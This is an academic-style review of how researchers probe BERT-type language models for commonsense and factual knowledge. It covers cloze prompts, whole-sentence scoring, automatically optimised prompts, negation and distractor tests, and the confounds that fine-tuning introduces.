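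Adding one short word to a prompt can change a model's answer. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that BERT completed "has the position of [MASK]" with *bishop* for 9.5% of the people in a test. Adding "a" before [MASK] raised the figure to 50.9%. *Bishop* was the recorded answer for 27.3%. Safavi and Koutra review studies that paraphrase prompts systematically and conclude that BERT-type models typically give inconsistent answers, although further pre-training aimed at consistency helps a great deal.

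### Answers longer than one token

Allowing only one token per blank rules out many answers. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) checked how many of 194 country names each model splits into several tokens. Case-sensitive BERT splits 32% of them, case-insensitive BERT 27%, and RoBERTa 88%. *Togo* is one token in case-insensitive BERT but two in case-sensitive BERT. A test that compares several models can use only answers that are single tokens in all of them, so each added model can shrink the test.

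Weir and colleagues allowed only words from the norms as candidates, which stops irrelevant words from outranking the target but cannot supply answers missing from the model's vocabulary. Loureiro and Jorge (2022), in *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision*, instead enlarged the vocabulary by giving the larger BERT a new token for each of the roughly 117,000 word senses in WordNet, including those with multiword names.

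They made the vector for a sense by averaging the vectors that BERT produces for the word in sentences where annotators had marked that sense, then combining the result with vectors from the dictionary definition. They then fitted a linear map from these vectors into the space of BERT's vocabulary, using ordinary words for which they had both kinds of vector, and left BERT's own weights unchanged.

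The new tokens also let testers specify which sense of a word they mean. Ordinary BERT completes "A mouse is made of [MASK]" with *wood*, *clay* and *bone*. With the token for the rodent, the enlarged model's first three answers are *round bone*, *bone* and *leg*. With the token for the computer device, they are *fluorocarbon plastic*, *glass* and *wire glass*. For the third sense, a timid person, all three are kinds of wood.

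Loureiro and Jorge tested this model on SenseLAMA, a collection of 52,000 facts from WordNet, Wikidata and ConceptNet. In an easier subset of 2,925 facts, the model chooses among 4,960 common word senses. The table shows five of its ConceptNet relations.

| Relation | Facts | First answer right | Right answer in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is made of | 18 | 44% | 61% |
| Is part of | 33 | 36% | 76% |
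| Is a | 120 | 28% | 63% |
| Is used for | 162 | 7% | 36% |
| Has property | 47 | 4% | 38% |

The samples are small, but the order is similar to that in Weir and colleagues' experiment, where materials and categories also scored well above adjectives. The single-token limit and ambiguous nouns are therefore unlikely to explain all of BERT's weakness with properties. When the model had to choose among all 117,659 senses, its first answer was right for 7% of the full collection and 24% of the easier part.

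These results also depend on the form of the question, because Loureiro and Jorge put the concept's dictionary definition before each prompt. On the easier part, adding the definition raised the MRR from 0.26 to 0.36. The gain was larger for WordNet facts (0.30 to 0.43) than for ConceptNet facts (0.19 to 0.23). Some of the gain probably comes from definitions that contain the answer, so that the model doesn't have to recall it. For example, WordNet defines the animal sense of *mouse* as any of numerous small rodents, which states its category.

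### Scoring whole sentences

A tester can avoid the blank altogether by comparing complete sentences, which may contain answers of any length. For a masked language model, the usual score is the sum of log probabilities from the first section. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) examined this sum, called the pseudo-log-likelihood, in detail. As a formula, it is

PLL(S) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other words of S),

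where wₜ is the word at position t and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose a model gives the following invented probabilities for two short sentences.

| Hidden word | "Lemons are sour" | "Lemons are sweet" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | −7.0 | −9.8 |

The cloze prompt "Lemons are [MASK]" uses only the third row, where *sweet* scores slightly higher than *sour*, so the model answers incorrectly. With the full score, the same model correctly chooses *sour*, because it gives *lemons* a much higher probability in "[MASK] are sour" than in "[MASK] are sweet".

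The score is called "pseudo" because it is not the logarithm of the sentence's probability. A left-to-right model predicts each word from the earlier ones, and multiplying the probabilities of the words gives the probability of the whole sentence. A masked model predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides, so the link between *lemons* and *sour* counts twice, once when *lemons* is hidden and once when *sour* is hidden.

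Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces cause a further problem. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of *souvenir*, which BERT splits into *so*, *uven* and *ir*. Even if the word is surprising in its sentence, each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, so the original formula gives the word far too high a score. In the paper's test sentences, the formula even tended to rate sentences with more tokens as more probable.

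Kauf and Ivanova's correction hides the current piece of a word together with the later pieces of the same word. This removed the odd effect of length and brought BERT's scores closer to those of GPT-2. On a standard test of whether the model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the improvement was small, for example from 85.4% to 86.7% for the smaller RoBERTa. The correction does not fix the distortion that arises when a word has common synonyms and shares its probability with them, as *computer* does with *laptop*. Kauf and Ivanova therefore recommend the score mainly for closely matched sentences and multiple-choice tests.

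#### One test for both kinds of model

Wiland and colleagues built such a multiple-choice test, called BEAR, for both masked and left-to-right models. It covers 7,731 facts under 60 relations. For each fact, a program writes one sentence per candidate answer, and the sentence with the highest score counts as the model's answer. In their example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, higher than the versions with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8). Within each relation, every candidate is the right answer equally often, so a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer. In LAMA, by contrast, *Antarctica* is the recorded answer to 72% of the questions about continents.

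The larger RoBERTa chose correctly for 21.5% of the facts and the larger BERT for 19.9%, while guessing would give 4.7%. A version of GPT-2 of about the same size scored 19.0%, and Llama 2, a left-to-right model from 2023 with 13 billion weights, scored 66.9%. On LAMA's encyclopedic facts, Zhong and colleagues had found the opposite order, with the larger BERT at 32.2% and the larger RoBERTa at 23.6%. The two tests use different facts and different scoring, so no single cause of the reversal has been established. Wiland and colleagues suspect that LAMA favours models trained largely on Wikipedia.

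BEAR has three wordings for each relation, and BERT's overall score varied by only about half a percentage point between them. Scores on single relations varied far more. The smaller BERT's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the sentences mentioned a "governmental seat" instead of a "capital", while the Llama 2 models showed no such drop. Differences in wording can cancel out across 60 relations, but they can't in a test of only one, such as "has".

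Accuracy also fell significantly when Wiland and colleagues scored only the answer instead of the whole sentence. Dividing each total by the number of tokens, which seems a fair way to treat longer answers, tended to lower accuracy too. The later pieces of a long word are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so they raise the word's average score.

BEAR does not test commonsense properties, which are hard to include because each question needs exactly one right answer among its candidates. Wiland and colleagues left out the relation between an object and its material because Wikidata often lists only a few of the materials, so a model could lose credit for a true answer. Most of the properties in the feature norms have the same problem.

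#### How sure the model is

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) used BEAR to test whether models are right as often as their scores imply. They turned the scores of the candidate sentences into probabilities with softmax and took the highest probability as the model's confidence. In the lemon example, with only two candidates, the confidence would be 0.94. A well-calibrated model is right in about 94% of the cases where its confidence is 0.94.

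Masked models were the most overconfident. With one wording, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 45 percentage points for the larger BERT and 44 for the larger RoBERTa, compared with 8 for Gemma 7B, a left-to-right model from Google. The double counting in the pseudo-log-likelihood may contribute to this overconfidence, because it exaggerates differences between sentences.

The best estimates came from asking each question in five wordings and averaging the confidence, counting it as zero for any wording that led to a different answer. This reduced the average gap to 20 points for the larger BERT and 14 for the larger RoBERTa. An answer is therefore more likely to be wrong when paraphrases of the question lead to different answers.

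### Prompts that a program finds

Petroni and colleagues treated LAMA scores as a lower limit on what a model had learned, because a better prompt might retrieve more. Other researchers then searched for better prompts automatically, and Zhong and colleagues compared three methods on LAMA's encyclopedic facts.

Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected candidate wordings by searching text and by paraphrasing, then kept those that gave the most correct answers on a separate set of training facts. AutoPrompt (2020) builds prompts that need not make sense. It puts a few placeholder tokens between the subject and the blank, then repeatedly swaps one of them for whichever token should most raise the probability of the correct answers in the training facts. Its prompt for people's citizenship ends in "badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK]".

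Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, replaces the prompt's wording with vectors that need not correspond to any token. It adjusts these vectors by gradient descent, as in ordinary network training. The basic version uses five vectors of 768 numbers each, so it learns 3,840 numbers for each relation while BERT's weights stay fixed.

Such a prompt doesn't count as fine-tuning here, but it does require training. It resembles a frozen probe attached to the input instead of the output, and like a probe, it can learn answers from its training facts. No fact appears in both the training and the test data, but the two sets share patterns. For example, most continents in the data are *Antarctica*, and the maker of a BMW is usually BMW. A simple classifier using only the associations between words in a subject's name and the answers got 24.6% of LAMA's facts right without any language model.

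As a control, Zhong and colleagues ran the prompt methods on a network with BERT's design but random weights, which cannot have learned any facts. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% right, compared with 50.8% on the pre-trained model. Nearly all of its correct answers on the random network came from vectors that made the network give the most common answer for the relation. AutoPrompt got none right on the random network and 44.6% on the pre-trained one. Its score on the pre-trained model may still partly reflect common answers, because for six relations its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

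Zhong and colleagues also divided LAMA's facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if the simple classifier or a partly or fully randomised BERT could predict it after training on the same data, and hard otherwise. The table gives the smaller BERT's accuracy.

| Prompt | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
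| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 11 points overall but by only about 2 on the hard facts. OptiPrompt still leads them by almost 9 points on the hard facts, so it probably retrieves some facts that ordinary wordings miss. Zhong and colleagues caution that even some of the hard facts might be predictable from the training data in ways their classifiers did not find.

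The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) also considers it unclear whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into the model, and recommends prompts that people can interpret. This risk would be at least as great for commonsense properties such as what an object is made of, where a few common answers are often right.

Choosing the best of several handwritten prompts is a mild form of the same search. Apidianaki and Garí Soler's highest figure for the larger BERT comes from whichever of 11 wordings scored best on the nouns they were testing, so it is slightly inflated. The effect is small because choosing among so few wordings gives little opportunity to fit the answers by accident.

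### When a blank suits the fact

Some kinds of fact may suit a fill-in-the-blank question better than others. In *The Maskability Index*, Pouramini and Afsharizadeh (2026) tried to measure this with T5, a Google model that takes in one text and writes another. T5's pre-training included restoring missing stretches of text and continuing a text, so they could ask the same question with a mask or as an unfinished sentence.

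They first calculate how far down the model's list of predictions the right answer lies. For the question why someone works as a waitress, one recorded answer is "to earn money", and its three tokens have ranks 1, 53 and 1. The average, 18.3, is called the DepthRank (DR), and lower is better. The index compares the average DepthRank for the two forms of prompt:

MI = (DR without mask − DR with mask) / DR without mask.

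Pouramini and Afsharizadeh report an index of 38.6% for HasProperty, one of nine relations they took from ATOMIC, a database of everyday knowledge. This means that using a mask improved the average rank of the right answers by 38.6%, for example from 100 to 61.4. For xIntent, which records why a person does something, the index is −65.7%, so the mask made the average rank about two-thirds worse.

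The six relations with short answers, such as locations, uses and properties, scored between 35% and 49%. The two relations about what a person needs or wants, which usually need a phrase as the answer, scored 4% and 19%. T5's written answers broadly followed this pattern. On a measure of word overlap with the recorded answers, the mask raised the score for HasProperty from 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered it for xIntent from 0.43 to 0.40.

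If the result holds more widely, the fill-in-the-blank format is unlikely to explain poor scores on properties, since properties are among the facts that suit it. But the evidence comes from the base version of T5, nine relations and an index calculated with five examples per relation. The experiments also involved fine-tuning, so the index probably describes a lightly fine-tuned model. Very common tokens distort the averages too. Answers to xIntent usually begin with "to", which T5 predicts easily, and this lowers their DepthRank regardless of what the model has learned about people's reasons. The same test does not work on BERT, because its pre-training did not teach it to continue a sentence.

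### What a failed prompt can show

A cloze prompt tests a model and a sentence together, so a single failure could be due to either. If Weir and colleagues had used only the shorter "has" prompts, the larger RoBERTa would have seemed to know almost nothing about what things have. Its higher score on prompts with "Everyone knows that" shows that it knows more.

A failure shows how the model responds to that particular sentence, which is what matters to someone who intends to use it. It becomes evidence of missing knowledge when it persists through changes that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase, a longer answer or a comparison of whole sentences. BERT's trouble with adjectives remained substantial under all 11 of Apidianaki and Garí Soler's wordings, and accepting synonyms such as *deadly* for *lethal* raised the scores without removing the problem. It also appears in SenseLAMA, where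 neither ambiguity nor word length interferes. This makes a real gap in BERT's knowledge more likely, though reporting bias could also make a model give a low rank to a property it has partly learned.

Failed prompts cannot prove that a model lacks a fact, because an untried prompt might still retrieve it. A program can search for better prompts by adjusting them to known answers, but the more freely it can adjust them, the weaker a correct answer is as evidence that the model learned the fact in pre-training. With OptiPrompt, even a network with random weights gets a fifth of the facts right.

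## Does a correct completion show that the model knows the fact?

BERT correctly completes "Birds can [MASK]" with *fly*, but it also completes "Birds cannot [MASK]" with *fly*, and with a slightly higher probability. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, take such pairs as a sign that BERT fills the blank by association. *Birds* and *fly* often occur together in text, and a model that had learned only this link would complete the first prompt correctly without knowing what birds can do.

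Researchers test whether a model has learned more than an association between words by changing the prompt so that the associated word is the wrong answer.

### Adding "not"

Kassner and Schütze manually added negations to LAMA's prompts. They assumed that a prompt and its negated version share no correct answers, so an unchanged answer suggests that the negation had no effect. On 2,996 ConceptNet facts, the larger BERT gave the same top answer to both versions 31% of the time, and the smaller BERT 35%. Two versions of ELMo, an older model with a different design, did so 54% and 64% of the time.

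The rest of BERT's ranking changed less than its first answer. For the larger BERT, the Spearman correlation between the rankings for plain and negated ConceptNet prompts was 0.89. Kassner and Schütze also compared the rankings for plain prompts about different subjects, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. In most parts of LAMA, adding "not" changed the ranking significantly less than changing the subject did.

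The 31% can't be read as an error rate, because the same answer may be true after "not" if BERT's answer to the plain prompt was false, and a changed answer can still be false. The category test with 18 nouns gives a clearer result because it compares a true completion with a false one. In plain sentences, both sizes of BERT gave the true completion a higher probability for every noun, for example *bird* over *tree* in "A robin is a [MASK]". When the sentences were negated, both gave the false completion a higher probability every time, again favoring *bird* over *tree* in "A robin is not a [MASK]".

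More natural sentences gave a different result. The same suite of tests includes 16 sentence frames, half of them chosen as things people might really say. One is "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very [MASK]", where *easy* is the true option and *difficult* is the false one. The larger BERT preferred the true word in all the natural negated sentences and in none of the unnatural ones. Natural statements are probably also more common in the training text, so this success may itself come from association.

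Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, object to giving the prompts without context. People read "Birds cannot fly" as a general claim about birds and reject it, but the sentence also occurs in quizzes, fiction and remarks about ostriches. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, yet hardly anyone has a reason to write it. If a model predicts *fly* after "Birds cannot", the error may therefore come from misjudging the context rather than from mishandling the negation.

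Gubelmann and Handschuh write prompts that supply the situation. One begins "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw" and continues "However, she does like to [MASK]". They chose *draw* because it was the larger RoBERTa's top prediction when the prompt said only that Jessica is a printer and likes to do something. A model that ignored the negation would be likely to repeat *draw*, because the word fits Jessica and has just appeared in the prompt. Using prompts like this, they reach a much more optimistic view of how these models handle negation.

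The two results are compatible. The Jessica prompts require a model to use a negation given earlier in the prompt, whereas "Birds cannot [MASK]" requires it to produce something birds can't do, which text seldom mentions. BERT can therefore fail on the bird prompt even if it processes "not" correctly.

Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for BERT to learn from them. They trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The language had 200 invented subjects in ten groups, and 20 adjectives in ten pairs of opposites. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones that followed from them. So rarity alone doesn't explain the problem, at least in this small language. After being fine-tuned to label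 sentences as true or false, the model made no errors on new ones.

### A misleading word before the prompt

A word someone has just seen can influence their next answer, an effect psychologists call priming. Kassner and Schütze placed a wrong answer before the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", and BERT answered *talk*. They used only prompts that the larger BERT had answered correctly without the extra word, so its accuracy started at 100%. The table gives its accuracy on 146 ConceptNet facts with the wrong answer added. The examples come from another part of LAMA.

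| What comes before the prompt | Example, before "Munich is located in [MASK]" | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 48% |
| The answer to another prompt of the same type | Somalia? | 40% |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | Prussia? | 17% |
| The same, followed by 20 short neutral sentences | Prussia? "This is great." … | 29% |

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT often answers correctly despite a random word. That holds for most of LAMA, but on the ConceptNet facts, adding a random word eliminated more than half of BERT's correct answers. The 31-percentage-point difference between the effects of the random word and the tempting one is a better measure of distraction by a rival answer, because it excludes the effect of the odd format.

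The format also makes the wrong answer more likely. In ordinary writing, a statement that follows "Talk?" is likely to be about talking, so *talk* may be a reasonable prediction of the text. The paper has a more natural example that avoids this problem. When a sentence introduces Tancred as "regent of Antioch" and leaves blank the city he helped to conquer, BERT fills in *Antioch* instead of *Jerusalem*.

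A model that passes the misleading-word test keeps its answer when a competing word is present. If it fails, its original answer may still reflect something learned in pre-training, but a user could not rely on the model to give that answer in a longer text that mentions other candidates.

### Opposite relations

A model could also answer from the topic of a prompt and ignore the relation stated in it. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* by asking models for a word's synonyms and its antonyms, which should never be the same.

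They made their prompts from ConceptNet entries, using several templates for each relation, such as "X and Y are opposite" and "X is the opposite of Y" for antonyms. A program filled in the first item and produced grammatical variants, for example with or without an article. It then kept the variant with the lowest perplexity under OpenAI's first GPT model (roughly, the most probable wording) and masked the second item. This selection raised the share of recorded answers in the larger BERT's top ten, averaged over 32 relations, from 15% with the average template to 20%.

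The table shows how often a model gave the same first answer when asked for a synonym and for an antonym of the same word.

| Model | Same first answer |
|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 45% |
| Larger BERT | 37% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 22% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 19% |
| GPT-3 | 47% |

Kwon and colleagues also found that 32% of recorded antonyms appeared among the larger BERT's top ten answers to a synonym prompt. The same kind of prompt produced only 28% of the recorded synonyms, although that figure comes from a different set of words. Opposites such as *hot* and *cold* occur in similar sentences, so a model that learns from context easily confuses them with synonyms.

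Part of the overlap comes from the prompts. The first version of *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2019) reported the same first answer in 61% of cases for the smaller BERT and 58% for the larger. The revision changed the choice of sentences and test words but not the models, and the figures fell by 16 and 21 points. Fine-tuning on ConceptNet raised accuracy but did not remove the overlap.

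BERT's answers about materials show the bias towards *wood* that Weir and colleagues noticed. In a sample of 100 things that Kwon and colleagues examined, *wood*, *metal* and *glass* each appeared among the smaller BERT's top ten answers more than 70% of the time, and its first answer for what butter is made of was *wood*.

Kwon and colleagues also looked for association directly in BERT's training text. They counted how often both items of a ConceptNet entry occurred together in Wikipedia and the book collection, and how often the first item occurred at all. BERT did better when the pair was frequent and worse when the first item was frequent for other reasons. Both effects fit the conditional probability

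p(answer | concept) = sentences with both words / sentences with the concept.

Suppose *sour* occurs in 50 of the 1,000 sentences that mention lemons, a share of 0.05, and *wet* occurs in 50 of the 100,000 that mention water, a share of 0.0005. BERT should then predict *sour* more easily than *wet*. A model that learned facts from sentences that state them would show the same pattern, because those sentences also contain both words. The pattern therefore does not prove that BERT learned only co-occurrence.

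### The right concept or a similar one

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) compares whole sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model passes if it gives the property a higher probability after the right concept. Because the property stays the same, a general preference for common properties doesn't help the model.

Misra and colleagues took the properties from an extended version of the CSLB norms. The extension fills gaps in the original, where people had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals. The extended norms cover 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

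One study paired each true sentence's concept with four wrong ones. One was random, and the others resembled the right concept in category, in properties or in the words that appear near their names in text. For the stripes of a zebra, the wrong concepts were a bat (random), a horse, a deer and a giraffe. The study tested 22 models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Even the weakest chose the right concept over a random one 71% of the time, but no model exceeded 76% against similar concepts. The best model beat all four wrong concepts in 53% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. Random comparisons therefore overstate what a model has learned, since telling a zebra from a bottle requires only a rough sense of what animals are like.

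The next tests introduce an invented animal, which should inherit the properties of its category. The examples in the table are new but follow the paper's templates, and the scores are averages over all 22 models. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Example of a correct sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar animals | A bear has fur. | 67.1% |
| Invented animal | A wug is a bear. Therefore, a wug has fur. | 68.9% |
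| Distractor first | A dax is a dolphin. A wug is a bear. Therefore, a wug has fur. | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a bear. A dax is a dolphin. Therefore, a wug has fur. | 47.2% |

The second row rules out memorised phrases, because no training text contains the sentence "a wug has fur" with this meaning. The model could still be relying on an association between *bear* and *fur*, since both words are in the prompt. With a distractor, the wrong sentence ends "a dax has fur" but is otherwise the same as the correct one, so *bear* appears in both. To choose correctly, a model has to keep track of which invented animal is the bear. On average, the models could not do this when the distractor came in between.

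The score in the second row also includes correct answers that cannot come from inheritance. When a model got the familiar animal wrong, for example by favoring the completion that dolphins have fur, it still got the invented one right 41% of the time. If it had consistently applied the same mistake to the invented animal, it would have been wrong every time.

The averages combine different kinds of model. Left-to-right models did much worse when the distractor was close to the question, and the largest of them, GPT-J, fell to 26 points below chance. Masked models also lost accuracy, but the distractor's position had no systematic effect on them. The pattern was similar with other invented words and with "is a type of" in place of "is a". All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and Misra and colleagues note that worked examples in the prompt might help larger models.

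### Three tasks about categories

*COMPS* gives the model the category in the prompt. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models organise things into categories without such help. In the first task, the model is given one thing and has to pick the most similar in kind from 21 candidates. For the football club Inter Milan, the right answer is another club, Pohang Steelers, not the city of Milan. The second task asks whether a statement such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" is true. The third gives a sentence and asks for the most specific category it supports. "Dolly is running on the grassland" shows that Dolly is an animal, but not that she is a mammal or a horse.

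The table gives the smaller BERT's accuracy. In the zero-shot column, the model scored complete sentences. Peng and colleagues also graded the second task by chains of categories, such as horse, mammal and animal, where an answer counts only if the model is right about the property for every category in the chain.

| Task | Guessing | Zero-shot | Frozen probe | Fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
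| Find the same kind of thing | 5% | 20% | 16% | 27% | 80% |
| Judge a property | 50% | 49% | 62% | 68% | 91% |
| Judge it along a whole chain | 7% | 23% | 24% | 23% | 91% |
| Choose a category in context | 28% | 38% | 34% | 50% | 86% |

The 20% in the first row is better evidence for BERT than it looks, because Peng and colleagues removed the questions that GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on how often words occur together, could already answer. That kind of association therefore gives wrong answers on the remaining questions, but BERT still did four times as well as guessing. It also ranked wrong candidates from a related category above those from an unrelated one.

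The chain result is harder to interpret. Without further training, BERT did no better than chance on single properties but three times better than chance on whole chains. A model that answers "true" to almost everything would produce this combination, because it gets right every chain in which the property holds throughout.

Even after fine-tuning, 78% of BERT's errors on single properties came from accepting false statements. Peng and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the article whose words best matched each false statement, and BERT accepted the statement more often when the match was close. One of their examples is "Monuments are used for decoration". A Wikipedia article on a temple mentions a monuments fund and painted decoration, without saying that monuments decorate anything.

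In the third task, the errors came from association with a name. In 73% of the cases where BERT chose the wrong category, it made the same choice without the sentence. It had apparently learned which category usually goes with the name Dolly and chose that one regardless of the sentence.

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested chains of categories in another way. Without training new weights, they compared BERT's vectors for a pair of words with those of labelled pairs and copied the label of the nearest one. When this method correctly found that A is a kind of B and B a kind of C, it also found that A is a kind of C 82% of the time. This is higher than its overall accuracy of 66% on such pairs, so its answers are somewhat consistent. The failures in the other 18% of cases may be due to BERT or to the simple method of reading its vectors.

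### Would people pass?

People make some of the same mistakes, at least at first. The robin sentences come from a 1983 experiment in which Fischler and colleagues measured electrical activity in readers' brains. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the brain responds more strongly if the word is unexpected. For "A robin is not a …", this response indicated that readers expected *bird* more than *tree*, and BERT likewise gives *bird* the higher probability. These readers surely knew that a robin is a bird. Their early response reflects what the preceding words bring to mind, and a cloze probability may be closer to that response than to a considered judgement.

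It is unclear how people would do on several of the other tests. Kassner and Schütze assume that "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" would mislead nobody, but they report no experiment with people. Misra and colleagues call it an open question whether people can ignore the distractors in their tests. Peng and colleagues did test people, who scored between 80% and 91%, so impossible questions don't explain BERT's low scores on those tasks.

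Association is also part of what feature norms measure, since they record what comes to mind when people read a word. A model that has learned which words go with *bear* has learned something the norms were designed to capture. This is a good defence of the claim that BERT predicts what people say about bears, but a weaker one of the claim that it knows bears have fur, because someone who knows this can also tell a bear from an animal without fur and apply the fact to a bear they have never heard of.

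### The minimum evidence for "knows"

A correct answer to "A bear has [MASK]" is some evidence that a model knows bears have fur, but the model should also do better across the test than a system that always gives the most common answers for the relation, or one that is given the answer choices without the question. Otherwise, the model may just be answering *fur* for any animal, as it might answer *wood* for any object.

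The model should then prefer "A bear has fur" to the same sentence about a similar animal without fur, such as a dolphin. This preference should hold when the wording changes and when the prompt includes an irrelevant sentence about another animal. Finally, the model should apply the fact to a new case, such as an invented kind of bear, with a distractor in the prompt so that it cannot find the answer just by associating *bear* with *fur*. People should answer the same items, because a model's error means little if most people make it too.

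A model can pass such checks on a single fact by luck, so the study needs enough facts to compare the results with chance. It should also report how many facts pass every check, as Misra and colleagues do for their four wrong concepts, because the average for each check can be fairly high even if few facts pass them all.

Failure on a bare negated prompt should count as weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since "Bears do not have [MASK]" has many true completions that people would rarely write. A negation test is more informative if it offers a true and a false option in a sentence that someone might say.

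## Why test a model without fine-tuning it?

Researchers who test BERT with cloze prompts leave its pre-trained weights unchanged. If they first fine-tuned it on labelled examples of the task, the examples might teach it the facts they want to test.

1. The aim is to find out what a model learned in pre-training.
2. Labelled examples can teach the model answers, or shortcuts to answers, that it did not have before.
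3. A score after such training therefore mixes two sources of knowledge, and nothing in the score shows how much came from each.
4. So the tester should question the model before training it on the task.

Weir and colleagues use this argument when they contrast their cloze tests with earlier studies that trained classifiers to pair concepts with properties. In their tests, they write, the associations "fall out" of pre-training. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke (2022), in *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders*, say more directly that without fine-tuning, any ability a test reveals must belong to the pre-trained model. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, make the same point about much larger models. They add that commonsense knowledge is so vast and varied that labelled examples are expensive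 to collect.

The argument against fine-tuning applies only to testers who want to know what a model learned in pre-training. In *Transformer Networks of Human Conceptual Knowledge*, Bhatia and Richie wanted a working model of what people know, so they fine-tuned a pre-trained network on feature norms. Their network predicted human knowledge about new concepts and new features, and for that purpose it hardly matters which stage of training supplied the knowledge.

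The argument is also stronger for successes than for failures. If a model completes a prompt correctly without training on the task, the answer came from pre-training or from a hint in the prompt. If it fails, it may still have learned the fact, as the results on prompt wording showed. The argument concerns only where an answer came from. A model that completes "Birds can [MASK]" by word association did learn that association in pre-training, so testing without fine-tuning correctly traces the answer to pre-training but doesn't show that the model knows anything about birds.

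### The test on which BERT beat people

The experiment by Forbes and colleagues shows the risk in the second premise most clearly. They divided their 514 objects into 411 for training and 103 for testing, and used the same 50 properties for both. BERT therefore had roughly 20,000 labelled pairs to learn from before it judged sentences about the new objects. The table shows the F1 scores. One macro average weights each object equally, and the other weights each property equally.

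| | Micro F1 | Macro F1 by object | Macro F1 by property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Commonest answer for each property | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| GloVe vectors with a trained classifier | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| ELMo vectors with a trained classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Human estimate | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

This result surpasses human performance, as Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke say, but only on micro F1. People score 4 points higher when every object counts equally and 13 points higher when every property does.

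The human figures are also too uncertain to settle whether BERT or people do better, because they come from one expert who judged 50 random samples. About 18% of all the pairs are true, so a sample of 50 should contain about nine true ones. If the expert recognised six of the nine and wrongly accepted three others, precision and recall would both be 6/9, and F1 would be 0.67, the reported figure. Recognising one more would have raised F1 to 0.74, BERT's score. The macro averages are no more reliable, since 50 samples supply only about one pair per property and one for every two objects.

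In an earlier version of the paper, Forbes and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen and trained only a classifier on top, as they did with the other models. BERT outperformed all the others only when they fine-tuned the whole network, a step they call vital for good performance. The pre-trained model was the same both times, so the improvement came from changing its weights. BERT may have learned new facts from the labels, or it may have learned to use facts it already had.

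A second task in the same paper gave BERT less help from object names. Forbes and colleagues collected labels for 1,024 objects in photographs, including the actions people would take with each. A model then had to judge whether an action and a property go together, such as plugging something in and needing electricity. BERT's micro F1 was 0.37, against 0.23 for a coin flip and 0.40 for the human expert. On macro F1, which weights each property equally, BERT scored 0.25, the coin flip 0.26 and the expert 0.67. BERT predicted most properties either perfectly or not at all. Forbes and colleagues conclude that such models associate much information with object names but don't capture how actions and properties are related. The expert's micro F1 of 0.40 suggests that the labels were hard to guess for anyone who could not see the photographs, so the gap in macro F1 is the better evidence here.

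### What a peach has in common with an apple

One of the test questions is whether a peach is eaten in summer. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke point out that the training data gives the answer "yes" for apples, bananas, oranges and pears. A model can therefore answer correctly by learning that peaches resemble those fruits, without learning when people eat peaches.

Some test objects have even closer matches in the training data. In the object lists, *bicycle* is in the test set and *bike* is in the training set, and *sofa* and *couch* are also split between the two. For these pairs, a model needs to know little more than that the two words mean the same thing.

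In this way of dividing the data, called a concept split, the test concepts never occur in training, but all the properties do. To find out how well a model could do using similarity alone, Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke tried a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each test concept the labels of the training concept with the most similar vector. If the closest concept to *peach* is *pear*, then whatever is true of pears counts as true of peaches.

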